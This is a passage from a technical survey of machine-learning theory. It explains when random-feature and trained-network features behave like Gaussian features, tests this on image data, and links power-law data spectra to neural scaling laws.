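A small example shows the effect of the largest weight. With 100 inputs, 100 exactly perpendicular rows of length 1 and the sign activation, the features are 100 independent random signs. (The sign function is not smooth, but a very steep tanh gives almost the same result.) If every weight is 0.1, the prediction has variance 1 and lies between −0.5 and 0.5 with probability 38.27%, compared with 38.29% for a standard Gaussian.

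If the first feature has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the prediction still has variance 1, but it is always +1 or −1. This difference from a Gaussian can affect the test error. If the label is the sign of f₁·x, where f₁ is the first row of F, this network makes no mistakes. In the Gaussian equivalent, the first feature is 0.798 f₁·x plus independent noise, so its sign is wrong 21% of the time.

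Hu and Lu's setting makes such a solution very unlikely. A fixed β is nearly perpendicular to every row of a random F, so each feature correlates only weakly with the label, and training is unlikely to give any one of them a large weight. Hu and Lu proved that, with high probability, the largest trained weight exceeds the typical size of about 1/√p by at most logarithmic factors.

### From training error to test error

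The trained weights are independent of a new input's features, so the central limit theorem applies directly. The test error then depends only on Q and M, as in the formula of Gerace and colleagues. But the weights trained on real features differ from those trained on Gaussian ones, and equal training errors do not imply that both sets of weights give the same Q and M.

Hu and Lu solved this by changing the training objective slightly. If one adds τ·wᵀΣw to the objective L, where Σ is the covariance of the Gaussian features, the minimum changes at the rate

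$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\min_w\big\{L(w)+\tau\,w^\top\Sigma\,w\big\}\Big|_{\tau=0}=\hat w^\top\Sigma\,\hat w=Q ,$$

where ŵ is the solution at τ = 0. The replacement argument works for the modified objective too, so the minimum has the same limit for both kinds of features at every small τ. As a function of τ, the minimum is concave, which means that its slope at zero must also have the same limit, provided that the limiting curve has no corner there. This is the extra assumption about the Gaussian model. A second added term, proportional to M, gives the covariance in the same way.

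### Losses with many minima

The argument depends on strong convexity, which guarantees that adding or removing one example moves the solution only slightly. A non-convex loss can have two distant minima with almost equal values. Removing one example may then change which is lower, so the solution jumps even though the minimum value barely changes.

Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found a proof that follows only the minimum value. They replaced the examples all at once but gradually, using the features

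$$\sin(t)\,X+\cos(t)\,G ,$$

where X contains the real features and G the Gaussian ones, and t runs from 0 to π/2. If both have mean zero and the same covariance, so does the mixture at every t. They also replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation based on an average over many weight vectors, much like the integral in the replica method.

Their theorem covers any features with light enough tails, whether or not they come from a network, and predictors that depend on several weighted sums of the features instead of one. The central condition is that the allowed weights lie in a "domain of Gaussianity", a set of weight vectors for which the weighted sum of the features of a random input is approximately Gaussian. For random features, the largest weight must be small compared with the length of the weight vector w.

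Without this condition the equivalence can fail, even for independent random signs. Saeed and Montanari gave the example of a loss that equals |1 − |f|| for predictions f between −2 and 2, and 1 elsewhere. Putting all the weight on one sign feature makes every prediction ±1, so the training loss is zero for any number of examples. With Gaussian features and enough examples per feature, the training loss stays above some positive constant for every weight vector w of length 1.

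Montanari and Saeed needed further conditions for the test error. One sufficient condition is that, in the Gaussian model, any weights whose test error differs from the minimizer's also have a noticeably higher training error. This excludes networks that can fit the training data exactly in many ways. For those networks, Montanari and Saeed proved the weaker statement that the lowest and highest test errors among all near-perfect fits are each the same for real and Gaussian features, if each varies continuously with the allowed training error in the Gaussian model.

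They tested the theory on a non-convex problem with the predictor tanh(w·σ(Fx)) and squared loss. With 200 examples and 100 inputs, the training and test errors closely matched those of the Gaussian model. The trained weights satisfied the condition even though the simulation did not constrain them.

The results also cover neural tangent features, the gradients that define the neural tangent kernel. The paper takes these gradients with respect to the first-layer weights of a two-layer network. No comparable result existed for these features before, even for convex losses.

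### Maximum-margin classifiers

When the training data are linearly separable, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because scaling up a separating w always lowers the loss. Gradient descent still settles on a direction, the one that maximizes the margin

$$\min_{i\le n}\ y_i\,w\cdot\sigma(Fx_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|w\|=1 .$$

The theorems above do not apply to this classifier, because the margin is a minimum over the examples, not an average. The margin is the largest κ at which some w makes the mean squared shortfall below κ equal to zero, but two training sets can have almost identical averages and very different margins. Suppose a network can give 999 of 1,000 examples a margin of 0.5, while the last example limits the overall margin to 0.1. At κ = 0.5, the mean squared shortfall can be as small as 0.4²/1,000 = 0.00016, compared with zero for a training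 set whose margin is 0.5.

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues overcame this in *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) by writing the solution as a weighted combination of support vectors, the examples that lie exactly at the margin. They proved that the number of support vectors is proportional to n. Because so many examples determine the classifier, no single one can change the margin much, and the argument for averages can be used.

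They concluded that the margin and the test error have the same limits for real and Gaussian features, so the ratio p/n at which the data become separable, where Gerace and colleagues found the logistic peak, is also the same. The theorem holds for random features and for features with independent entries. A large body of work on Gaussian features, beginning with Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 replica calculation of the margin, can therefore carry over.

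### Cases without a proof

The max-margin theorem requires an activation that is twice differentiable with bounded derivatives and satisfies E[σ(z)] = E[σ″(z)] = 0. The condition E[σ″(z)] = 0 means that the Hermite coefficient c₂ is zero, which excludes the common fluctuation caused by the input's length. Every smooth odd function with bounded derivatives qualifies, but ReLU does not. Montanari and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too, citing earlier simulations.

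For ridge regression, the theorems of Mei and Montanari and of Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette already cover ReLU, so Hu and Lu's ReLU simulation illustrates a proven case. With logistic loss, Hu and Lu's proof does not extend to ReLU, because the features no longer have mean zero. They suggest subtracting the mean and fixing the sum of the weights, which determines how much the mean contributes to the prediction. The existing argument should then work for each value of the sum. Someone must still show that it works for all values at once, since training sets the sum.

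Kinks in the loss seem to be a smaller problem. Hu and Lu outline how to treat the hinge loss by rounding its corner over a width δ, which changes the training error by at most a constant times δ. The rest of the proof still holds if δ shrinks slowly enough as p grows, though convergence is slower. They expect similar smoothing to work for activations and penalties.

Non-random matrices F are harder to handle. Most of Hu and Lu's argument works for any fixed F with nearly perpendicular rows and a bounded norm, but they used the randomness of F to bound the largest weight. For the Hadamard and cosine matrices of Gerace and colleagues, the evidence in these papers is therefore limited to the replica formula and simulations.

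Wen and colleagues note that many recent papers assume the equivalence, explicitly or implicitly. It can also be used to calculate more than error rates. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) used it to calculate the joint distribution of a logistic classifier's confidence and the true probability of the label. With the penalty tuned optimally, the gap between the two showed a pattern like double descent as the network widened. An empirical Bayes classifier, which averages over many weight vectors and whose penalty is set from the training data, was well calibrated but had a higher test error.

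## Tests on real data and on features of trained networks

The Gaussian equivalent of a random features model depends on the features only through their mean and covariance. For Gaussian inputs and random weights, the covariance is close to μ1²FFᵀ + μ*²I. That formula does not apply to photographs, which are not Gaussian, or to trained networks, whose weights are not random. But one can still run many images through a network, measure the covariance of its features, and test whether Gaussian features with that covariance give the same training and test errors as the network's own features. From 2020 on, several groups tried this, first with artificial images and then with real ones.

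### Images from trained generators

In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) used image generators, neural networks that turn a vector c of independent Gaussian numbers into a picture. A generator can produce as many images as needed, so its covariances are easy to measure accurately. A small random network computed the labels from c instead of the pixels, because a picture's label should depend on its content and not on every pixel.

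They studied two learning problems. The first was logistic regression on random features of greyscale images from a generator trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The second was a two-layer network with two hidden units, with both layers trained by stochastic gradient descent using each image once. In one test of this network, the images came from an invertible generator with 6.3 million parameters, which turns 3,072 Gaussian numbers into the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

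In both problems, the theory depends on the generator only through two matrices, the covariance of the learner's inputs with one another and their covariance with c. Goldt and colleagues estimated these matrices from generated samples. They then predicted how the test error of logistic regression varies with the number of examples and how that of the two-layer network changes during training. The simulations followed the predicted curves closely, but Goldt and colleagues do not quantify the remaining gap.

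Goldt and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem for generators with one layer, x = σ(Ac), where the rows of A have length 1. Hu and Lu's theorem requires all rows of the weight matrix to be nearly perpendicular, but this one allows some strongly correlated rows, as long as the fourth powers of all the inner products between different rows add up to much less than √d. With d = 10,000, √d is 100, and two rows with correlation 0.9 add 1.3 to the sum. Their theorem also restricts the learner's weights, and more so if σ has a nonzero Hermite coefficient c₂, as ReLU does. For deep generators and for weights that come out of training, the equivalence remained a conjecture.

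### Any features, with measured covariance

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) generalized this approach in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*. The features φ(x) can come from any fixed map, including the hidden layers of a trained network. The label depends on a second set of features u, which the learner does not see. Their Gaussian covariate model replaces φ(x) and u with jointly Gaussian vectors that have the same covariances. For this model, they proved formulas for the training and test errors under any convex loss with a ridge penalty, and they conjectured that the formulas hold for many real data sets and feature maps. Clarté and colleagues, discussed above, extended their calibration formulas to the same model.

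For a real data set, u and the weights that turn it into labels are unknown, and many choices of them fit the labels exactly. Loureiro and colleagues showed that for ridge regression the choice does not affect the formula's result, as long as the label is a linear function of u. The formula needs only the variance of the labels and their covariance with the features, which can both be computed from the data.

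Let x₁, …, x_p be the eigenvalues of the measured feature covariance, and let bᵢ be the covariance between the label and the combination of features along the i-th eigenvector. With unlimited data, linear regression on the features would explain bᵢ²/xᵢ of the label variance in that direction. The part it could not explain is A = E[y²] − Σ bᵢ²/xᵢ. With n examples, the predicted test error on the labels is

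$$\frac{A+\sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{x_i}\big(\frac{\kappa}{x_i+\kappa}\big)^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_i\big(\frac{x_i}{x_i+\kappa}\big)^2},\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}+\sum_i\frac{x_i}{x_i+\kappa}=n .$$

The effective penalty κ and the denominator play the same roles as in the earlier account of double descent.

Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, later proved this formula for ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty, with an error of order 1/√n. The proof assumes that the features have mean zero and a bounded covariance, and that smooth functions of the feature matrix stay close to their averages. Any feature map with a bounded slope satisfies the last condition if the inputs are Gaussian. The proof does not cover real images, so the evidence for them is experimental.

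### Ridge regression on real images

Loureiro and colleagues first used MNIST, labeling even digits +1 and odd digits −1. They ran ridge regression on the raw pixels, on 1,953 random features, and on 1,953 features from the scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters. They also tried the kernel to which the random features converge at infinite width. They measured the covariances on the full data set and trained on smaller random samples of it. The predicted errors matched the simulated ones for all four methods, and the double descent peak appeared where predicted.

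Loureiro and colleagues' second data set was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 2,352 units to tell clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. They saved the network before training and after 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data, and used the last hidden layer of each copy as the feature map. The theory again matched the simulated training and test errors.

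Training also reduced the covariance from full rank to a rank of 380 after 200 passes. With almost no penalty, the interpolation threshold is where n equals the rank, so training moved the threshold from 2,352 examples to about 380.

One weakness of this experiment is that the network was trained on the whole data set, including the images later used for testing. Schröder and colleagues kept the training and test images separate in a similar experiment with a ReLU network on MNIST. They used a quarter of the images to train the network, another quarter for ridge regression on its features, and a tenth for testing. They used the other 40%, about 28,000 images, only to measure the covariance of the 2,352 features. The predictions were still very accurate at every stage of training and for several ridge penalties.

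With the best penalty for each case, the random features of the untrained network beat linear regression on the pixels. The features got worse early in training, then improved far beyond their starting point. Loureiro and colleagues had also found that random features beat those from early training, in an experiment with generated images.

The prediction has to fail when n approaches the size of the data set. The covariances are measured as if the data set were the whole population, and a method with enough features can fit every label in it. A is then zero, and the predicted error falls to zero as n grows. Loureiro and colleagues saw this failure with a kernel method on about 7,000 images of the digits 8 and 9, where the theory predicted perfect generalization near n = 7,000 but the real test error levelled off.

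### Why the square loss is forgiving

These images are far from Gaussian, so it may seem strange that the formula works at all. The reason is that ridge regression uses very little information about the distribution of the data. Its weights depend on the training data only through ZᵀZ and Zᵀy, and the test error of the weights ŵ is

$$\mathbb E[y^2]-2\,\hat w\cdot b+\hat w^\top\Sigma\,\hat w ,$$

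where b is now the vector of covariances between the label and each feature. Everything here is a second moment, either of the training sample or of the population. Skewness, heavy tails and clusters can affect the result only by changing how the sample moments scatter around the population ones. Random matrix theory predicts the same scatter for a broad class of distributions, though not for all. As described above, multiplying each feature vector by a random number can change the sample spectrum without changing the covariance.

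The classification error is much more sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Suppose the labels are ±1 and the product of label and prediction, yf, has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.4. The mean squared error is then 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, whatever the distribution. If yf is Gaussian, the sign of the prediction is wrong 6.7% of the time. If yf is 0.2 or 1.0 with equal probability, the sign is never wrong. Treating the label and the prediction as jointly Gaussian with the same second moments gives signs that disagree 18.7% of the time.

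Loureiro and colleagues found that, on MNIST with the square loss, the Gaussian covariate model correctly predicted the mean squared error but not the classification error, even though both were computed from the same fitted weights.

With logistic loss, the weights also depend on the shape of the data distribution. Loureiro and colleagues ran logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, with animals as one class and everything else as the other. The theory did not match the learning curve for these photographs, but it did match when they used generated images and took the labels from a trained network. They also plotted histograms of the predictions for 2,048 examples and 1,024 pixels. The histogram agreed with the theory for generated images, but its tails differed from the theory for real photographs.

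They had done a more demanding test with generated colour images, using features from a network trained on such images. The theory agreed well with the results of logistic regression on these features at four stages of training.

Generated images are probably easier because they are functions of a Gaussian vector c, so a generator followed by a network is also a function of c. If the slope of this combined function stays bounded as the dimensions grow, it satisfies the conditions of Schröder and colleagues' theorem for ridge regression. A match on generated images is therefore weaker evidence about photographs than it might seem, even when the images look realistic. Loureiro and colleagues left open whether some other model of the labels could reproduce the logistic curves on real data. A later section describes similar problems with data made of several distinct clusters.

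### Test error from the training data alone

Measuring a covariance requires many more examples than features. This is out of reach for the gradients of a large network, which have one entry for each of its millions of parameters. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, avoided the problem with generalized cross-validation, a formula that Craven and Wahba proposed in 1978. It predicts the test error from the training error and the eigenvalues s₁, …, s_n of the Gram matrix:

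$$\text{test error}\approx\frac{\text{training error}}{a^2},\qquad a=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda}{s_i+\lambda}.$$

Here a is the fraction of the examples left over after subtracting the effective number of fitted directions, as in the Marchenko–Pastur equation above.

The earlier leave-one-out argument explains the square. With the loss (y − z)²/2, adding an example moves the prediction for it from u, the value without it, to a value z for which

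$$y-z=\frac{y-u}{1+\gamma}.$$

The number γ is nearly the same for every example, and 1/(1 + γ) is close to a. So each training residual is about a times the residual the example would have as a test point, and squaring gives the formula. In the earlier ReLU network with 200 features, 200 examples and λ = 0.1, the regression fits about 100 effective directions. This makes a about 0.5, and the test error is about four times the training error.

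Wei and colleagues tested this on residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, with 18 to 101 layers. They used the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters as features. Ridge regression on these features approximates fine-tuning the whole network. For networks pretrained on the ImageNet photographs, it came much closer to fine-tuning than regression on the last layer did. The table gives the classification errors and the correlation between predicted and actual test error over many training set sizes and penalties. The predictions are for the mean squared error, not the classification error.

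| Data set and network | Fine-tuning | Gradient features | Last layer | Correlation of predicted and actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% | 0.996 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 0.999 |
| Food-101, 101 layers | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 0.979 |

For a randomly initialized network on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation between predicted and true error was 0.996, and more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. The formula was least accurate for the smallest penalties. An estimate based on the length of the weight vector, as in many classical bounds, was negatively correlated with the true error (−0.48 to −0.79), because the length grew so fast with n that the estimate rose while the test error fell. Formulas that use only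 the eigenvalues were less reliable than cross-validation.

Wei and colleagues proved that the gap between the formula and the true error shrinks roughly like 1/√n at a fixed penalty, if the sample covariance obeys a strong form of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Because this law involves the population covariance, which is unknown for images, they tested it indirectly by checking that two of its consequences agree with each other on the data.

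Their theory does not include label noise explicitly, because noise can be represented by an extra feature √t·ξ, where ξ is the noise, with weight 1/√t in the target. As t goes to zero, ridge regression cannot use this feature, and the problem becomes ordinary regression with noisy labels. The unexplained part A acts as noise for the same reason.

The eigenvalues of the pretrained gradient features decayed more slowly than those of the random ones, so their effective dimension was higher, although one might expect pretraining to compress images into fewer dimensions. Pretraining helped because it aligned the labels better with the directions of large variance. In the formula for the test error, this moves the label variance bᵢ²/xᵢ to directions with large xᵢ, which ridge regression fits first. Loureiro and colleagues did see the rank of the features collapse on Fashion-MNIST, but they looked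 at the last hidden layer of a network trained to completion on the same two-class task.

### From trained weights to the covariance

All these tests take the features of an already trained network as given, and the theory predicts how well a new output layer will do on them. The error A of the best possible output layer is also measured. The theory predicts how quickly the new layer's error approaches A as n grows, but it doesn't explain why training produced features with a small A.

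Schröder and colleagues replaced the measured covariance with one computed from the network's weights. In their random networks, the rows of each weight matrix are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance C_ℓ, which can favour certain directions and depend on the weights of earlier layers. The feature covariance still follows the layer-by-layer recursion of their 2023 work, except that the coefficients are computed for Gaussian inputs to σ with variance Tr(C_ℓΣ_{ℓ−1}), where Σ_{ℓ−1} is the feature covariance of the previous layer. They proved this for two layers and conjectured it for more. In simulations with three tanh layers and 1,000 inputs, they made the first two weight matrices identical and let the covariance of the third depend on them. The predicted test errors still matched the simulated ones.

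One can also put trained weights into the recursion, although the theorem does not cover them. Schröder and colleagues tried this on Gaussian inputs with the covariance of MNIST images. The prediction was accurate for a three-layer ReLU network trained on 1,400 examples at a low learning rate. The features of such a network act like a linear function of the input plus noise, yet they gave a lower test error than ridge regression on the inputs.

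Training changes the linear part and the noise covariance of the features' Gaussian equivalent, so the same ridge penalty can shrink some directions of the input less than others. The fit improves if the target depends on those directions. Random features with no preferred directions could not have produced this improvement, because the penalty then shrinks all directions of the input alike.

In a second experiment, the network trained on 40,000 examples. The recursion's predictions were excellent for the untrained network but worsened as training went on. Schröder and colleagues suspect that the weight matrices had developed a few unusually large eigenvalues. Many rows would then share a direction and, as with heavy-tailed weights, the higher-degree terms of σ might no longer reduce to independent noise.

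## Power-law data and the link to neural scaling laws

Most of the exact results so far assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. Images and text do not behave like this. When one ranks the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix from largest to smallest, the j-th is roughly a power of its rank:

$$h_j\propto j^{-\alpha}.$$

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, measured an exponent α of 1.35 between ranks 11 and 200 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 input values each. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found approximate power laws in the same photographs and in text embeddings from the language model GPT-2, which represents pieces of text as lists of 768 numbers.

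A spectrum like this has no natural cutoff. Principal component analysis compresses data best when a few eigenvalues stand well above the rest, so that the other directions can be discarded as noise. If the exponent of 1.35 held at every rank, the directions beyond the first 100 would still contain about 12% of the variance.

Power laws also appear in the performance of large networks. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the test loss of language models fell as a power of the number of parameters when training text was plentiful, and as a power of the amount of text when the model was large enough. When either parameters or text ran short, the loss levelled off until that quantity was increased. These relationships, called neural scaling laws, help developers decide how to divide a budget between model size and data. Kaplan's fits implied that parameters should grow faster than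 data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained models for longer on more text and found equal exponents for the two, which implied that they should grow in proportion.

For linear regression on isotropic data without label noise, the ridgeless error decreases linearly with n and reaches zero at n = d, rather than following a power law.

### How a nonlinearity extends the power law

Maloney and colleagues passed 15,000 CIFAR-10 images through a random first layer and varied the number of features p. With a linear layer, all eigenvalues beyond rank 3,072 were zero, because every feature is a linear combination of the same 3,072 inputs. With ReLU, the power law continued past that rank, up to roughly the smaller of p and the number of images. Its exponent was slightly lower than that of the raw images.

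On isotropic data, the extra eigenvalues would form the flat tail near μ*² described earlier. That tail is flat because two preactivations (the inputs to σ) are almost uncorrelated. With d = 3,072, their correlation ρ is typically about 0.02. On data with a power-law exponent of 1.35, ρ is typically about 0.3, and it stays there however large d becomes because a few strong directions dominate every feature.

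For Gaussian inputs, the covariance of two features is still the sum of c_k²ρᵏ over the Hermite degrees k, if each preactivation has variance 1. Along the eigenvectors of the input covariance, the degree-2 term expands as

$$\rho_{ij}^2=\sum_{a,b}h_ah_b\,(F_{ia}F_{ib})(F_{ja}F_{jb}).$$

The degree-2 part of the features has the same covariance as a linear layer whose inputs are the products x_a x_b, with variances h_a h_b, and whose weights are the products F_ia F_ib. This layer has many more inputs than the original one. Similarly, the degree-k part has eigenvalues close to products of k input eigenvalues. These products are all equal for isotropic data, and a layer with far fewer than d² features mixes them into a flat tail. When the data follow a power law, the products vary in size.

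To find how the products fall with rank, suppose that h_j = j^(−α). The product for the pair (a, b) is then (ab)^(−α), so ranking the products means counting pairs of whole numbers by the size of ab. There are 236 pairs a < b with ab ≤ 100. The 236th largest product is therefore 100^(−α), the same size as the 100th input eigenvalue. For ab ≤ 10,000 there are 46,784 pairs. In general, about (X/2) ln X pairs have a product of at most X, and solving for X gives

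$$j\text{-th largest product}\approx\Big(\frac{\ln j}{2j}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

The products of pairs of input eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, decay with the same exponent as the input eigenvalues, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. With 3,072 inputs there are 4.7 million pairs, and about 12,500 of them have a product at least as large as the smallest input eigenvalue. A wide layer can therefore extend the spectrum well past rank 3,072.

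The Gaussian equivalent with white noise, μ0 + μ1Fx + μ*ξ, does not reproduce this extension. Maloney and colleagues note that linearizing the kernel in the inputs describes the largest eigenvalues very well but not the small ones. Gaussian features with the same full covariance as the real features do have the right spectrum.

### A theorem for one layer, and measurements on many

Paquette and colleagues proved that the exponent survives a random layer under the following conditions:

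- The inputs are Gaussian, and their eigenvalues h_j are of order j^(−α) with α > 1.
- The weights are independent standard Gaussians.
- The activation function is a polynomial of degree k.
- The input dimension d is at least p^(1/k+ε) for some fixed ε > 0, or at least p if the activation is linear.

Then, with probability approaching 1 as p grows, the j-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance, divided by p, is of order

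$$\Big(\frac{\ln^{k-1}(j+1)}{j}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

for all j up to a constant times p/(ln p)^(k+1). The remaining eigenvalues also fall as j^(−α), up to powers of ln j. The condition on d ensures that there are more products of k inputs than features. For a quadratic activation, 1,000 inputs are enough for somewhat fewer than a million features.

The proof ranks the products by size and splits them into blocks. For the block of the largest products, the random weights change each eigenvalue by a factor between 1/2 and 3/2. The later blocks double in size, and their total contribution is no larger than the last eigenvalue of the first block. Products that contain the same input more than once need separate treatment because their random weights are correlated.

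This result describes very large networks. With p = 10,000 and a quadratic activation, p/(ln p)³ is only 13, so the sharp bound covers few eigenvalues unless the constant is large. The logarithm also distorts the measured exponent. For inputs with α = 1.31 and a quadratic or cubic activation, fitting a straight line between ranks 11 and 200 on logarithmic axes gives an exponent between 1.06 and 1.17. For the cubic, the predicted curve appears only at ranks of a billion or more.

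The theorem does not cover common activation functions, which are not polynomials. In simulations with ReLU and with the step function (1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise), the leading eigenvalues still followed the power law, but the step function's spectrum then flattened out at a floor. Paquette and colleagues attribute this floor to the Hermite terms of degree 3 and above, which contribute roughly a multiple of the identity, much like the noise in the isotropic case. These terms account for 18% of the average of σ² for the step function, and with 10,000 features the middle eigenvalue was within 1% of the predicted floor. For ReLU they account for only 2%, and the middle eigenvalue was still more than four times the predicted floor.

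Real photographs gave nearly the same result as Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. The feature spectra agreed to within a few percent for ReLU but differed by up to 30% for a cubic activation, which is more sensitive to the shape of the distribution.

Paquette and colleagues also measured how the exponent changes from layer to layer. They fitted it between ranks 11 and 200 in every layer of three kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a fully connected network with four hidden layers, a convolutional network, and ResNet-20, a small residual network. They skipped the first ten ranks because in trained networks these reflect differences between the ten image classes. The input's exponent is 1.35.

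| Network | Random weights | Trained, lowest intermediate layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | falls to 0.95 in the fourth layer | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Convolutional | 1.05 to 1.39 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | 1.13 to 1.34 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law over this range, but the exponent varied between layers. Paquette and colleagues compare this drift with the change of 0.14 to 0.25 that the logarithmic corrections produce in a single layer. The corrections may explain the drift in the random networks. The random fully connected network flattens the spectrum a little in each layer, whereas the random ResNet-20's exponent moves back towards the input's in the last three blocks. The corrections cannot explain the drift in the trained ResNet-20, where one layer's exponent was about 1.0 below the input's.

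The theorem does not cover exponents below 1, for which the total variance of the inputs grows with d and the Hermite degrees separate in the spectrum. For a cubic activation with α = 0.5, the spectrum begins with about d eigenvalues from the linear part, drops, and continues with eigenvalues from the products of three inputs. Within each group, the eigenvalues still fall with the data's exponent. At α = 0, all the input eigenvalues are equal, and the spectrum is the one for isotropic data, with a linear part above a flat tail.

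### From the spectrum to a scaling law

A nonlinear layer acts like a linear layer on a longer list of inputs, so Maloney and colleagues left out the nonlinearity and started from the longer list. Their inputs are D independent Gaussian variables with variances h_j = j^(−α), where D is larger than both p and n. The features are p random linear combinations of these variables, and the target is a random linear function of all of them, with weights of variance 1. Ridge regression fits the output weights.

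They found the exact test error for a vanishing penalty and no label noise. Write m for the smaller of p and n, and q for the larger. Then

$$\text{test error}=\frac{m\kappa}{1-m/q},\qquad \sum_{j}\frac{h_j}{h_j+\kappa}=m .$$

Here κ is the effective penalty from the account of double descent. It is now determined by whichever of p and n is smaller. If D is much larger than m, κ is proportional to m^(−α), and the error falls as

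$$m^{-(\alpha-1)} .$$

This is a scaling law with a plateau. When p is much smaller than n, the error falls as a power of p, and adding data barely reduces it. The roles of p and n are reversed when n is much smaller than p. Without label noise, the formula is exactly symmetric in p and n.

The error decays with exponent α − 1, so a small change in α can greatly change the number of features and examples needed. Halving the error takes about seven times as many of both when α = 1.35 and about a thousand times as many when α = 1.1. The theorem's conclusion that a layer preserves α is therefore less useful in practice than it sounds, because α has been measured to drift by about this much in finite networks.

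For α = 2 and 1,000 examples, the test error as a share of the target's variance is:

| Features p | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93% | 0.90% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.30% | 0.22% |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| Infinitely many | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The last column follows an expression that Maloney and colleagues fitted to simulations, in which the error is proportional to

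$$\Big(\frac1p+\frac1n\Big)^{\alpha-1}.$$

Starting from p = n = 1,000 with the best penalty, doubling both p and n cuts the error in half, to 0.15%, but doubling p alone only reduces it to 0.22%. Maloney and colleagues concluded that features and examples should grow together, in line with Hoffmann's result for language models.

The scaling law ends when p and n both exceed D. The error then drops to zero if there is no label noise, and falls as 1/n for any α if there is. Maloney and colleagues suggested looking for such a change of slope in language models, but none had been seen by 2022.

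### A formula for every width

The formula that Loureiro and colleagues tested on real images needs the eigenvalues of one particular network's features, so a network of another width requires a new measurement. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents for random feature regression*, derived a formula that averages over the random first layer as well. Its ingredients are the eigenvalues x₁, x₂, … of the kernel that the features approach at infinite width, and the target's coefficients β₁, β₂, … along the corresponding eigenfunctions. Let

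$$N_1=\sum_k\frac{x_k}{x_k+\kappa},\qquad N_2=\sum_k\Big(\frac{x_k}{x_k+\kappa}\Big)^2,$$

where N₁ is the effective number of fitted directions. Their equations for κ then reduce to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}=(n-N_1)\Big(1-\frac{N_1}{p}\Big),$$

and the predicted test error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\Upsilon}\left[\sum_k\beta_k^2\Big(\frac{\kappa}{x_k+\kappa}\Big)^2+\frac{N_1-N_2}{p-N_2}\sum_k\frac{\beta_k^2\,\kappa x_k}{(x_k+\kappa)^2}+\tau^2\Upsilon\right],$$

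$$\Upsilon=\frac1n\left[\frac{N_1^2}{p}+\Big(1-\frac{N_1}{p}\Big)^2\frac{p\,N_2}{p-N_2}\right].$$

The first sum is the error from shrinking the signal. The second is the additional error from having only p random features, and it vanishes as p grows. With infinitely many features, the equations for κ and Υ become those of the earlier formula.

Defilippis and colleagues proved that the relative error of the prediction is of order 1/√n + 1/√p, up to factors that are typically logarithmic, for data of any dimension. A relative guarantee matters for scaling laws because the test error goes to zero, so a fixed absolute error in the prediction would eventually exceed it. The proof requires quadratic functions of the eigenfunctions to stay close to their averages. Many nonlinear networks do not satisfy this condition, but Defilippis and colleagues expect the formula to hold much more widely, and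 its predictions matched experiments on real data. Paquette and colleagues list combining their spectrum with such an error formula as an open problem.

Maloney's model does satisfy the condition, so one can use the formula to check its conclusions. Without a penalty, they agree with the formula. With the best penalty and α = 2, the formula gives exactly the fitted expression in 1/p + 1/n. For α = 3 and p = n, the fitted expression is about 40% too high, but its power of n is correct.

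The advice to grow p and n together depends on the target. In Maloney's model, the target gives every variable a weight of the same typical size. Suppose instead that the target is the first variable alone, with α = 2, 100 examples and no penalty. With 1,000 features, the error is about 230 times that of an infinitely wide network. For Maloney's target, it would be only 11% higher than that of an infinitely wide network. Even with unlimited data, p random combinations of the variables determine the first variable only up to an error of order p^(−α), while an infinitely wide network trained on n examples has an error of order n^(−2α). The error for this target therefore falls with different exponents in p and n, and the network should have many more features than examples.

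Label noise has the opposite effect. In Maloney's model with very many features and no penalty, noise adds (α − 1)τ² to the error however many examples there are. A ridge penalty can remove this constant by limiting N₁. The error from shrinkage then falls as N₁^(−(α−1)), while the error from noise grows as τ²N₁/n. The two balance when N₁ is proportional to n^(1/α), and the total falls as

$$n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

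For α = 2, this rate is 1/√n instead of the noiseless 1/n. With noise of variance 0.001, the rate changes from one to the other at about 2,500 examples.

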